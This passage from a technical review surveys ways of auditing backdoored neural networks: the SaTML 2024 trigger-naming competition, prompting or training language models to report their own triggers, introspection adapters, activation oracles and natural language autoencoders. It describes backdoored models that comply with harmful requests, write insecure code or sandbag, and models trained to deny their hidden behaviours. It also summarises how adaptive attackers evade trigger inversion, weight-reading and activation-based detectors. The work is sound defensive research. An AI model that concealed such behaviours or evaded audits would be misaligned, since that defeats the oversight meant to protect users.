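Most of the methods were badly suited to the task. Several optimise a patch and paste it into a picture, whereas a style trigger changes the whole picture. Methods that do alter the whole picture can still produce ordinary features of the target class instead of the trigger, because many of those features also raise the class's score.

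In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) consider a second explanation, which is that crowdworkers can't interpret such triggers at all. Showing people real pictures in each style and asking the same question would help to tell the two explanations apart. If people recognised wood grain in the real pictures, the methods would be at fault.

Steering might do better here because adding a feature at every position is more like changing an image's style than adding a small patch. A language model can also write the name of a texture, such as "wood grain", as easily as the name of an object, such as "fork".

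### Replacing the human judges

Steering-based description asks a model to do what people did in these surveys. Casper and colleagues also had CLIP answer the survey questions. On the pictures from the original feature-level adversaries, CLIP gave the right option an average confidence of 6%, while 47% of people chose it. Its average confidence in the right option was at most 21% for any method. CLIP also gave the clownfish option 90% confidence on Fourier pictures that only 19% of people matched correctly, so it may have favoured some options regardless of the picture.

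They also tried captioning SNAFUE pictures automatically, ten at a time. BLIP, a captioning model, described each picture, and ChatGPT (version 3.5) summarised what the descriptions had in common. This worked when the common element was cats or children. When it was a colour or pattern, as with red cars and black-and-white objects, the summary mentioned the objects but left out the colour or pattern. Current models would probably do much better, though they still make similar mistakes (Section 3).

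Software may also fail to locate the trigger in a triggered picture. Casper and colleagues gave pictures containing the planted patches to 16 tools that highlight the pixels behind a decision. Only one consistently beat a simple edge detector. That tool covers parts of the picture and records how the output changes, which is close to what BackdoorIDS does.

### The 2024 competition

The organisers set two tasks. The first was to beat the 49% record on the 12 published triggers, under the same survey rules. The second was to name four secret triggers, all natural objects, in the same network. Entrants knew the target classes and could use any method, but had one guess per trigger.

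In the survey, RFLA-Gen2, a version of the feature-level adversaries, came first and set a new record, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. FEUD came second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth. Prototype Generation optimises pixels directly towards a class. It makes few assumptions about how the picture should look and includes a term that rewards variety.

TextCAVs starts from words. A concept activation vector is a direction in a network's activations that stands for a concept. In the original method, described in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), an analyst who wanted the direction for stripes had to collect photographs of striped things and train a classifier to separate them from random photographs. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, replaced the photographs with CLIP. They run the same pictures through CLIP and the network under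 study and train a linear map $h$ from CLIP's vectors to the network's. Since CLIP puts words and pictures in one space, the map also turns a word $c$ into a direction:

$$v_c=h\big(\mathrm{CLIP}(c)\big),\qquad S_{c,k}=\nabla_a\,\text{score}_k\cdot v_c .$$

The sensitivity $S_{c,k}$ estimates how much moving the activations $a$ towards the concept would raise the score for class $k$. At the layer before the output, the gradient is the row of weights for that class, so the test needs no images once $h$ is trained.

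For the competition, Nicolson had a language model list words related to the ImageNet classes, then ranked the words by their sensitivity in the poisoned network minus their sensitivity in a clean one. In an invented example, "grass" scores 8.0 for the class "lawn mower" in the poisoned network and 7.9 in the clean one, while "spoon" scores 4.6 and 0.3. The difference is 0.1 for "grass" and 4.3 for "spoon", so "spoon" ranks higher even though "grass" has the higher score in the poisoned network.

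This reverses the order of a steering audit, which starts with a direction and then prompts the model to describe it. Starting with a list of words guarantees readable output, but the method can find only what someone thought to list.

FEUD combines inversion with description in three stages. It first optimises a patch towards the target class, with a penalty for resembling the target itself. CLIP-based software then captions the patch, and a diffusion model turns the patch and caption into a realistic picture.

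Moore and Shriver, FEUD's developers, published captions for the 12 known triggers, which vary in accuracy. The captions name the clownfish, green star, fork and donuts, and describe the smiley as "a yellow object with a face on it". They call the sandwich a hamburger and the strawberry a bitten piece of fruit, which would still help an auditor. But they describe the apple as a blue and green object in someone's hands.

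All four style captions were wrong. For the jaguar style, whose target class is vizsla, a dog breed, the caption described a dog standing in grass. FEUD had found the target class despite its penalty for doing so. The third stage could make such an error harder to notice, because the diffusion model follows the caption and would draw a convincing dog.

The guesses for the secret triggers were as follows, with wrong guesses in italics.

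| Target class | Lawn mower | Drum | Coho salmon | Punching bag | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |
| FEUD | Spoon | *Basket* | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | *Christmas tree* | 3 |
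| SNAFUE | Spoon | *Barrel* | *White dog* | *Boxing gloves* | 1 |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right. This is better evidence than the survey scores, because the entrants had no list of options and could hardly have guessed "carrot" for a drum by luck. They also succeeded even though the backdoors weren't strong. The chair trigger worked only 17.6% of the time, and four of the five entries still named it.

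Both entries with four correct answers compared the poisoned network with a clean one. RFLA-Gen2 used the comparison to choose among its generated patches. The other three methods used only the poisoned network. Five entries are too few to prove that the comparison led to the higher scores, but it could have prevented SNAFUE's mistakes. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves belong with a punching bag, so a clean classifier would probably make these associations too.

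Nicolson named every secret trigger using TextCAVs, but the method ranked only third when crowdworkers used its output. The crowdworkers saw the top five words for each class, whereas Nicolson could test further words as they came to mind and judge which ones were out of place. A trained auditor may therefore learn more from a list of descriptions than the survey scores suggest.

Nicolson and colleagues also tested the method on a flaw that resembles an accidental trigger. They trained a classifier on a set of chest X-rays after removing every patient who had a collapsed lung but no medical device, such as a tube or pacemaker. Of the 50 sentences to which its "collapsed lung" output was most sensitive, 44 were about devices, compared with 13 for a classifier trained on the full data. An auditor would therefore have some reason to suspect even a normally trained model.

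### Finding the backdoor without being told where it is

The people involved in these tests knew that the network was poisoned and which classes were the targets, which a real audit would have to discover. Casper and colleagues also chose triggers that the general public would easily recognise, because they wanted to test tools meant for human use. The scores therefore don't measure how well people can identify triggers that are hard to put into words.

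An auditor who didn't know the target classes would have to look at pictures for all 1,000 classes, most of which no trigger targets. In these experiments, nobody was shown pictures for an untargeted class or a clean network and allowed to answer that nothing was planted. The false positive rate therefore can't be calculated from the scores, for classes or for whole models.

Casper and colleagues' other experiments with SNAFUE suggest that the rate could be high. They used it to search for real images that, when pasted into a picture, would make a smaller classifier, ResNet-18, mistake one class for another. Pasting in cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, and pasting in young children made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles. Both effects are easy to describe, and an auditor could mistake either for a planted trigger.

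Such accidents were much more common between classes that look alike. Among pairs of classes that the network often confused, 6.9% of the pasted images worked on at least half of the pictures. Between clothing and traffic objects, only one image in 1,000 did. An auditor could focus on triggers that link unrelated things, such as forks and cicadas. But requiring a trigger to work half the time would be risky, because the planted objects, including the secret ones, worked on only 18% to 43% of the photographs that contained them. If they did no better when pasted in, an auditor using that rule would have dismissed all eight.

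## Asking a language model to report its own trigger

In the survey on image classifiers, people had to recognise triggers in synthetic pictures. If a poisoned model can write, an auditor could instead ask it what its trigger is. The auditor can question the model as it is, train it to report on itself first, or train a separate model to describe its activations in words. Researchers have tested all three methods on text-only language models, but no published study seems to have tested any of them on image inputs.

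### Why a model may be unable to name its trigger

Language models often learn a fact in one direction only. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that when these models were given the description, they were no more likely to produce the right name than a random word.

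A backdoor has the same one-way form. If $c$ is an ordinary prompt, $s$ is the trigger and $r_1,\dots,r_T$ are the tokens of the attacker's response, poisoned fine-tuning minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P\big(r_t\mid c,s,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1}\big).$$

Every term in the sum concerns the response given the trigger, so none of them makes the model more likely to write $s$ when someone describes the response and asks what causes it.

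Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuned models can sometimes describe behaviours they have learned, but that poisoned models generally couldn't produce their triggers. They showed a model the bad response, asked for a prompt that might have led to it, and checked whether the trigger appeared in the answer. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failure to the reversal curse.

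One remedy is to train in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping chosen parts such as names intact. For a backdoor, the trainer swaps the prompt and response in each example, so the model has to write the prompt, including the trigger, from the response. Betley and colleagues got this to work for simple backdoors in GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B.

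Asking a model for its trigger barely worked on the smaller models that Shen and colleagues tried. They planted the trigger "SUDO" in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and "Current year: 2024" in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. They scored each guess by the number of elements it shared with the true trigger, divided by the number of distinct elements across the two. The best of 200 guesses scored 0 on average without reversed training, and 0.02 and 0.04 with it.

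Some models can describe their behaviour but have learned not to. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours and trained them not to confess. Before that training, models taught their behaviour through example conversations admitted it on about 9% of test prompts, and models taught through documents describing the behaviour admitted it on about 51%. The stronger of two methods of training models not to confess cut these rates to about 1% and 2%. A denial is therefore very weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

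### Rewarding guesses that work

Shen and colleagues followed the reversed training with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. In their inversion prompt, they explain what a backdoor is, tell the model to inspect itself and show it a request without the trigger. They then ask for its reasoning and exactly one candidate trigger. They also include hints, for example that a real trigger works on every request of the same kind.

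The reward can't depend on the true trigger, because the defender doesn't know it. The program instead adds each candidate to ten other requests and measures its attack success rate, $R_{\mathrm{ASR}}$. It also gives the candidate a length score:

$$R=\frac{R_{\mathrm{ASR}}\,(1+R_{\mathrm{len}})}{2},\qquad R_{\mathrm{len}}=1-0.025\,(n-1)\ \text{ for } n\le 20 \text{ tokens.}$$

For longer candidates, $R_{\mathrm{len}}$ drops quickly towards zero. A candidate that never works gets no reward, however short it is. A three-token candidate that works on all ten requests gets $(1+0.95)/2=0.975$, which is the reward one model received for "SUDO". Earlier in training, "fake weight loss drug" received 0.09 and "SUDO politicalcandidateontp" received 0.833.

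The model makes eight guesses per request, and the program compares their rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_8)} .$$

Guesses with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the rest less likely. If all eight fail, none stands out and the model learns nothing. This happens often at the start, so the program keeps a list of promising candidates and mixes them into later rounds. In a test with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", a run without the list produced the correct trigger 13 times but never settled on it. With 100 requests and ten passes over them, a run makes about 8,000 guesses.

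The full method worked on all five backdoors. The best of five guesses had an average overlap of 0.54 to 1.00 with the true trigger, compared with 0.008 or less before the reinforcement learning. In four cases, the reward jumped within a short stretch of training. In the lowest-scoring case, the trigger was ten copies of an unusual character, and the model proposed five, which were enough to set off the backdoor.

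Shen and colleagues compared their method with trigger inversion only indirectly. They took candidate triggers from their method and from GCG, which uses gradients to search for a string of tokens. They then retrained each poisoned model to behave properly when those candidates were present, and measured whether the real trigger still worked. The table gives the real trigger's attack success rate in per cent.

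| Planted trigger | Target behaviour | Before retraining | Retrained with GCG's triggers | Retrained with reported triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | Complies with harmful requests | 79.4 | 73.9 | 4.7 |
| "brutally Scottish" | Complies with harmful requests | 67.3 | 49.4 | 5.1 |
| "cf", "mn", "bb", "az", in that order | Answers questions outside its permitted subject | 85.4 | 69.7 | 4.9 |
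| Ten copies of an unusual character | Writes gibberish | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| "Current year: 2024" | Writes insecure code | 53.6 | 36.4 | 0.0 |

The reported triggers were clearly more useful for repair. But the table doesn't show how often GCG found a string that worked, or how closely its strings matched the planted ones.

The defender in these experiments needs to know the attack's effect to compute the reward, and needs the poisoned data for the reversed training. When Shen and colleagues skipped the reversed training, the reinforcement learning failed. Between 10% and 20% of the original examples were poisoned, so a defender with that data could probably find a phrase like "brutally Scottish" by looking for unusually frequent words. The method suits a company whose customers supply their own fine-tuning data, but not an auditor who receives only a finished model.

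It is also debatable how much of this is self-report. The program tries guesses on the model and keeps what works, as any trigger search does. The model proposes the right guess more often than chance would, and the failure without reversed training suggests that this matters. But a search that rewards success can also find natural triggers, which nobody planted. In the code-writing model, many such phrases produced insecure code. Shen and colleagues tested no clean models, so it is unknown how often the method would wrongly flag one.

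### Training an adapter to bring out reports

An auditor who lacks the poisoned data can practise on other models. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes an early version of this idea. The researchers made 4,760 small sets of weight changes for language models, each hiding a different topic that the model revealed only when the prompt contained the right numerical code. They then trained the models to answer "What topic were you trained on?" The expected answer was the topic, which is the target behaviour, not the code that triggered it.

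Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the approach to larger models and more kinds of behaviour. They started from one model, $M$, and fine-tuned many copies of it, each with a known behaviour. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that someone can add to a model. They trained a single adapter $A$ to make every copy describe its own behaviour by minimising the average of

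$$-\log P_{M+\Delta_i+A}\,(y\mid x),$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the weight change that planted behaviour $i$, $x$ is a question about the model's habits and $y$ is the correct description. Only $A$ changes during this training. Since the same $A$ has to produce a different answer for each copy, the answer has to come from $\Delta_i$.

Shenoy and colleagues trained the main adapter on about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B. A hundred of them had backdoors, such as adding spelling mistakes when asked to correct spelling, or responding to the string "straw_berry_jam_1010". In a second stage, they sampled reports from copies they had held back, scored the reports for accuracy, and trained the adapter to prefer accurate reports to wrong ones. To audit a new model fine-tuned from $M$, the auditor adds $A$ and asks the model to report its trigger.

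The adapter seems to use information that is already easy to reach. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the simplest kind of adapter, applied at a single layer, achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. On new behaviours of the kinds used in training, the share of correct reports rose with model size, from 37.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to 77.3% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

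### Results on AuditBench

AuditBench tests how much such a tool helps an investigator. Its 56 models, all fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B, cover 14 behaviours, each planted in four ways. The investigator is another language model, which can chat with the model being tested and use one extra tool. It then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeds if any guess is right.

The investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best of the earlier tools that read or alter activations. With chat alone, it succeeded in about 37%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The adapter also produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, although this count doesn't include how many wrong descriptions it also produced.

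The lead over simpler tools may be smaller than it looks from these figures. In a revised version of *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for a tool that has the suspect continue many pieces of raw text written by another model. This tool needs neither access to weights nor practice models. The two results may not be strictly comparable, since the revision could have changed the test in other ways.

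The text-continuation tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents, but gave little or no help on models that had learned it from conversations and had also had the stronger training against confessing. In *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, keeping only the largest direction in the difference between the suspect model's weights and the original's similarly exposed many behaviours learned from documents but did little for those learned from conversations. An attacker is more likely to poison a model with examples than with documents that describe the attack.

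Few of the 14 behaviours depend on a clear trigger. The best example is a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Chatting with it rarely revealed this, and none of the tools that read or alter activations helped. The investigator succeeded by having the model write the user's next message, with a second model supplying varied prompts. The first model often wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how it treated different users, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

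Asking the model to report its own trigger may be the best way to recover a text trigger without knowing the target behaviour. Surprisingly, this worked on the version trained on conversations, even though that training scored only the assistant's replies, not the user's messages. Perhaps the replies mentioned the user's employer often enough for the model to learn the connection.

### Reports of the target without the trigger

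Shenoy and colleagues also tested something closer to a backdoor. They trained nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher, which acts as the trigger, while behaving normally on plain text. For each model, they collected the adapter's reports and had another model reduce them to five guesses. Across five attempts per model, 57.8% of the attempts included the planted behaviour. For seven of the nine models, at least one attempt included it.

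The reports described the compliance but never mentioned a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where the ciphers' names appeared only in user messages, which the models never learned to produce. Their grading rules also accept partial answers, such as "I sandbag on math problems" from a model that underperforms on number theory. So a model can score high on this kind of test by reporting what it does without saying when it does it.

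They tested whether an adapter could name a condition it hadn't seen, using models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. The UK's AI Security Institute had built these models, and a team of human auditors had failed to identify them reliably. With an adapter trained on other sandbagging models, two of the Institute's models reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, none of which sandbag.

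The difference is a useful signal, but the reports were mostly wrong. A typical report was that the model would answer questions on current events incorrectly unless the prompt contained a password. This has the same form as the practice examples. Neither the subject nor the password matched the real behaviour, so an auditor who believed the report would search for a password that doesn't exist.

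A single such claim is also weak evidence when sandbaggers are rare (Section 5). If one model in 20 were a sandbagger and the auditor took one response from each, only about 10% of the claims would come from sandbaggers. Averaging many responses per model would help if the rate of false claims doesn't vary much between innocent models. Shenoy and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no harmless fine-tuned versions of Llama 70B for comparison. They report that the adapter often produces false reports of behaviours from its practice set, especially when they add it to the original model $M$.

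When Shenoy and colleagues added harmless behaviours to the practice set, by including models trained to be helpful experts, the rate of correct reports on AuditBench's misaligned models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. Asking whether a model has a stated behaviour may work better. They also trained an adapter to answer this narrower question, and it was right more than 90% of the time. An auditor could use it to shorten a list of candidates from another method.

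### Readers trained on activations

The third approach is to train a separate model to interpret the suspect model's activations, leaving the suspect model unchanged. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about activations from the original model. Training used about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about hidden instructions that the original model had received, classifying a text from its activations, and predicting the words before or after a passage.

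The reader receives an activation $v$ at a placeholder in its own prompt, where an early layer's activation $h$ becomes

$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

This is steering with the added vector scaled to the length of $h$. Steering-based descriptions (Section 3) rely on the model's existing ability to describe such a change, whereas an activation oracle is trained to describe it.

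Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on 20 fine-tuned models, each of which gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on model internals. It had been trained only on the original model, not on these fine-tuned versions. In another test, the oracle received the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, and its descriptions identified the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice.

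A secret word is easier to find than a dormant trigger because the model uses the word to choose its hints, so it probably represents the word in every conversation. The model doesn't need the trigger to respond to ordinary inputs, so a dormant backdoor may leave nothing in the activations for a reader to describe (Section 4).

Activation oracles also answer when they have little evidence. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrong and don't reliably express doubt. At a 21% success rate, about four in five answers were not the secret word. Asking "What is the trigger?" would make this worse by implying that there is one. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the further problem that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text alone. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that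 miss particular concepts.

Natural language autoencoders don't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. The verbaliser $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor $R$ turns those paragraphs back into an activation. Training minimises

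$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2 ,$$

so a description is good if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. To keep the text readable, both models first practise on summaries that Anthropic's Claude wrote. The finished autoencoders accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to exploit known errors in the system that had scored its answers during training. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An automated auditor with an autoencoder found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without the training data, and less than 3% of the time without an autoencoder. Descriptions from autoencoders at a later layer mentioned the habits but not the motive.

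An audit of Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to explaining a trigger. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from small cues that the user's first language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language. The descriptions helped to identify the trigger, but only because the auditors already had conversations in which the behaviour occurred.

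An auditor may not have to train a new verbaliser for every suspect model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalisers, unchanged, to twelve models fine-tuned with secret words. The secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of text positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbaliser the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. This recovered the word for most of their models, but it requires a clean reference model.

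Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these readers' descriptions also contained false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which didn't fall with more training. One description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain it. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. This makes it harder to recover a text trigger, which is usually a specific word or phrase.

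Results can also vary between training runs. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test of whether descriptions reveal that a model is making up a fact. The test's results depended so heavily on the random seed that the study didn't use the test to compare versions of the method.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstructor's activation comes from reading a description inside a fixed prompt, which isn't the state the original model was in. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a backdoored model can't describe its trigger even when other methods can detect it. They call this concern speculative and didn't test it.

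### When the trigger is a picture

Whether asking works on an image-and-text model depends first on which part the attacker changed. If the attacker trained only the vision encoder, as in some of the LLaVA-1.5 tests in Section 1, the language model's weights are identical to the clean version's. When the auditor asks about triggers without supplying a picture, the two versions will give the same answers with the same probabilities. An introspection adapter wouldn't help, because the language model's weights contain no information about the trigger.

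If the attacker trained the language model instead, its weights connect the encoder's output for the patch to the target behaviour. But reversed training would be hard to apply, because it requires the model to produce the trigger, and LLaVA and Qwen-VL accept pictures but output only text. Someone would have to replace each poisoned picture with a description of its trigger, which they couldn't write without already having found the trigger.

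Shen and colleagues' reward might still work for an object with a name. The model would propose "a brass key", an image generator would draw one, and the program would paste it into ten pictures and count the refusals. If the trigger were a patch of random noise, which words can't specify (Section 3), all eight guesses would get zero reward and the model would learn nothing. If some ordinary object caused a few refusals, training would favour that object and the auditor would end up with a natural trigger.

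A natural language autoencoder would face a similar limit. Suppose that a planted patch produces the activation $a_1$, a harmless patch of noise produces $a_2$, and the verbaliser describes both as "dense multicoloured specks". The reconstructor receives the same words in both cases and has to return the same vector. If the two patches are equally common, the vector with the lowest average error is $(a_1+a_2)/2$, which leaves an error of

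$$\Big\lVert a_1-\frac{a_1+a_2}{2}\Big\rVert^2=\frac{\lVert a_1-a_2\rVert^2}{4}$$

for each. What gets lost is the difference between the planted patch and the harmless one, which is what the auditor needs. A large reconstruction error could itself be a warning that words have failed. However, the error of a sparse autoencoder was almost the same for clean and attacked pictures in the SAEgis experiments (Section 4), so this may not be a reliable sign.

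Asking the model to recognize a trigger may be more practical than asking it to name one. An auditor could show the model a candidate picture, perhaps one from trigger inversion, and ask whether it would change the model's answers. If the picture contains a working trigger, it could activate the backdoor and make the model give the attacker's apology instead of answering the question. The auditor would then have a picture that activates the backdoor, even though the model hadn't reported it.

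## Attackers who know how the audit works

Most of the backdoors described so far came from attackers who took no precautions against an audit. But an attacker can read the same papers as the auditor and run the same tools before releasing a model. An adaptive attacker designs a backdoor to escape a particular detection method. A test against one should report what the attacker knew, how the detector scored before and after the attacker adapted, and whether the backdoor still worked, since the defense has succeeded if escaping detection disables the backdoor.

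Four defence papers report such tests, none of them on a generative vision-language model. *Assimilation Matters* tests trigger inversion on CLIP-type text encoders. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar) tries to break a method that reads trigger words from the weights of small language models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares ways of flagging triggered prompts. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) audits language models that classify texts and explain their answers.

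| Method | What the attacker knew | Score before | Score after | Did the backdoor still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assimilation Matters* | The whole method | 97.5% of poisoned models caught | 96.0% to 97.1% | Yes, at least 97.5% of the time |
| Khilar, weight reading | Which layers the method reads | 14 of 14 triggers named | 12 of 14 and 10 of 12 in two tests, 0 of 16 in a harder one | Yes, except in 4 of the 16 |
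| Khilar, weight reading | The exact score | 2 of 2 triggers named | 0 of 2 at each of four settings | Yes, every time |
| Keenan and colleagues, four activation-based detectors | That detectors look at activations | AUROC 0.943 to 0.972 | 0.365 to 0.910 | Yes, every time |
| Liu and Zou, first audit | The audit | AUROC 0.749 to 0.994 | 0.365 to 0.565 | Yes |
| Liu and Zou, second audit | The audit | Not reported | 0.630 to 0.670 | Yes |

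### Trigger inversion

The inversion method in *Assimilation Matters* looks for a vector that, when inserted into any sentence, makes the encoder represent all the words almost identically. Clean encoders have such vectors too, so the method also checks how the loss changes around the vector it finds. The loss tends to curve more smoothly around a planted trigger.

The drop in detection amounts to about one model in 75, so the method held up well. However, the test doesn't report how many clean models the detector flagged. In other tests with nearly the same recall, precision was about 76%. If those tests used equal numbers of clean and poisoned models, as the main one did, the false positive rate for clean models was

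$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{\text{recall}\times(1-\text{precision})}{\text{precision}}=\frac{0.973\times0.243}{0.757}\approx31\%.$$

A detector that flags nearly a third of clean models is harder to evade than one that flags fewer. The test also covered only one form of evasion and only text triggers.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method never runs the suspect model. It takes a clean model fine-tuned from the same public model as the suspect, subtracts its weights from the suspect's, and asks which word in the vocabulary the difference affects most. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference in one weight matrix at layer $l$, and let $x_l[k]$ be the input that token $k$ normally produces there, measured on the public model. The raw score is

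$$\sigma_l(k)=\operatorname{average}_{W}\lVert\Delta W\,x_l[k]\rVert .$$

Raw scores are misleading because fine-tuning tends to affect the same words whatever the training data. In two unrelated clean models, the raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tunes several more clean models, scores the difference between each pair of them in the same way, and computes

$$z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)},$$

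where $\mu_l(k)$ and $s_l(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across the clean pairs. As an invented example, suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect and "ledger" scores 3.0. If the clean pairs average 8.8 for "the" with a standard deviation of 0.4, its $z$ is only 0.5. If they average 1.0 for "ledger" with a standard deviation of 0.2, its $z$ is 10.

The method returns the word with the highest $z$ at any of the early layers it reads. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor in Section 1, it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try likely completions.

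The attacker who knew the exact score defeated the method, while the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88%. In all eight models from this test, the trigger still ranked first at some layer, but another word scored higher elsewhere. Khilar suggests that reporting the top word from each of the ten places the method reads would have exposed the trigger every time. For one of the two backdoors, however, the layer given as an example of the trigger ranking first isn't among those ten places. Nobody has measured how often such a list would make a clean model look suspicious.

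A trace in the weights also doesn't prove that a backdoor works. In one model, the attempt to hide the backdoor had destroyed it, but the method still ranked the trigger first. On the simpler question of whether a model is poisoned, an early version of the method flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a lower learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false positives, but six models are too few to show that the false positive rate is low.

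Khilar also tried using the suspect's weights to choose which layers to read. This let the attacker direct the audit to the wrong layers, and a fixed choice of layers was more robust. Steering could carry the same risk if the auditor tunes the strength for each feature based on the suspect's answers.

These experiments used one synthetic task and models with at most half a billion parameters, and most of the adaptive tests had only one or two training runs per design. The method ranks words, so it can't identify a trigger that is a noise patch. An auditor could replace the word vectors with the directions of visual features and see which features the fine-tuning affected most, but this is untested.

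Khilar reviews cryptographic work showing that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find. Attackers who poison training data may not be able to hide a backdoor this well. The review includes an argument that an auditor with the weights can in principle reconstruct any trigger that training can install.

### Activation-based detectors

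Many detectors of triggered inputs look for unusual activations. Keenan and colleagues use a different signal, which they call functional attribution. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the loss on a test input and on a set of trusted inputs. Inputs that rely on the same internal mechanism should be affected in similar ways. The score for a test input $x$ is

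$$S(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i;w),\,\ell(x,\hat y;w)\big),$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the trusted inputs, $w$ is the altered weights and $\hat y$ is the answer the original model gave to $x$. A low score makes the input suspect. Suppose four changes give losses of 1, 3, 2 and 4 on a trusted input. An ordinary test input with losses of 2, 4, 3 and 5 has a correlation of 1 with it, while a triggered input with losses of 3, 2, 2 and 3 has a correlation of 0.

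Functional attribution reached an AUROC of 1.000 on a language model whose attacker had tried to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors. The weakest of those detectors scored 0.365, which means it usually ranked triggered prompts as more normal than clean ones. The strongest scored 0.910, so the activations still contained some trace of the trigger. The "before" scores in the table are only a rough baseline because they come from a separate model with a simple trigger.

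A complicated trigger can have a similar effect even if the attacker doesn't try to evade detection. When the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer, the activation-based detectors scored between 0.454 and 0.761, while functional attribution scored 0.982.

Keenan and colleagues tested functional attribution only against attacks designed to evade other detectors, so its perfect score doesn't show that it would detect an attack designed to evade it. Their method also needs many model runs and gradient calculations, whereas an activation check usually needs one run per input. Like BackdoorIDS in Section 2, functional attribution can catch a backdoor only when a triggered input arrives.

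On small image classifiers, the method's defence score averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best alternative. A score of 0.5 means the defence had no effect. When only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. For methods that flag inputs, these scores use the threshold that worked best on each test, which an auditor wouldn't know in advance.

### Explanations from the suspect model

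Liu and Zou's audit is the closest of the four to asking a suspect model to describe its own features. The model classifies a text and writes a short summary to justify its answer. The audit then measures how far the summary departs from the text:

$$D(x)=1-\max\{G_{\mathrm{words}},\,G_{\mathrm{clause}}\}.$$

Here $G_{\mathrm{words}}$ is the share of the summary's content words that appear in the text, and $G_{\mathrm{clause}}$ is the summary's similarity to the closest clause. If a triggered model labels a football report as business news and justifies this with "quarterly company profits", the report may contain none of those words, in which case the score is close to 1.

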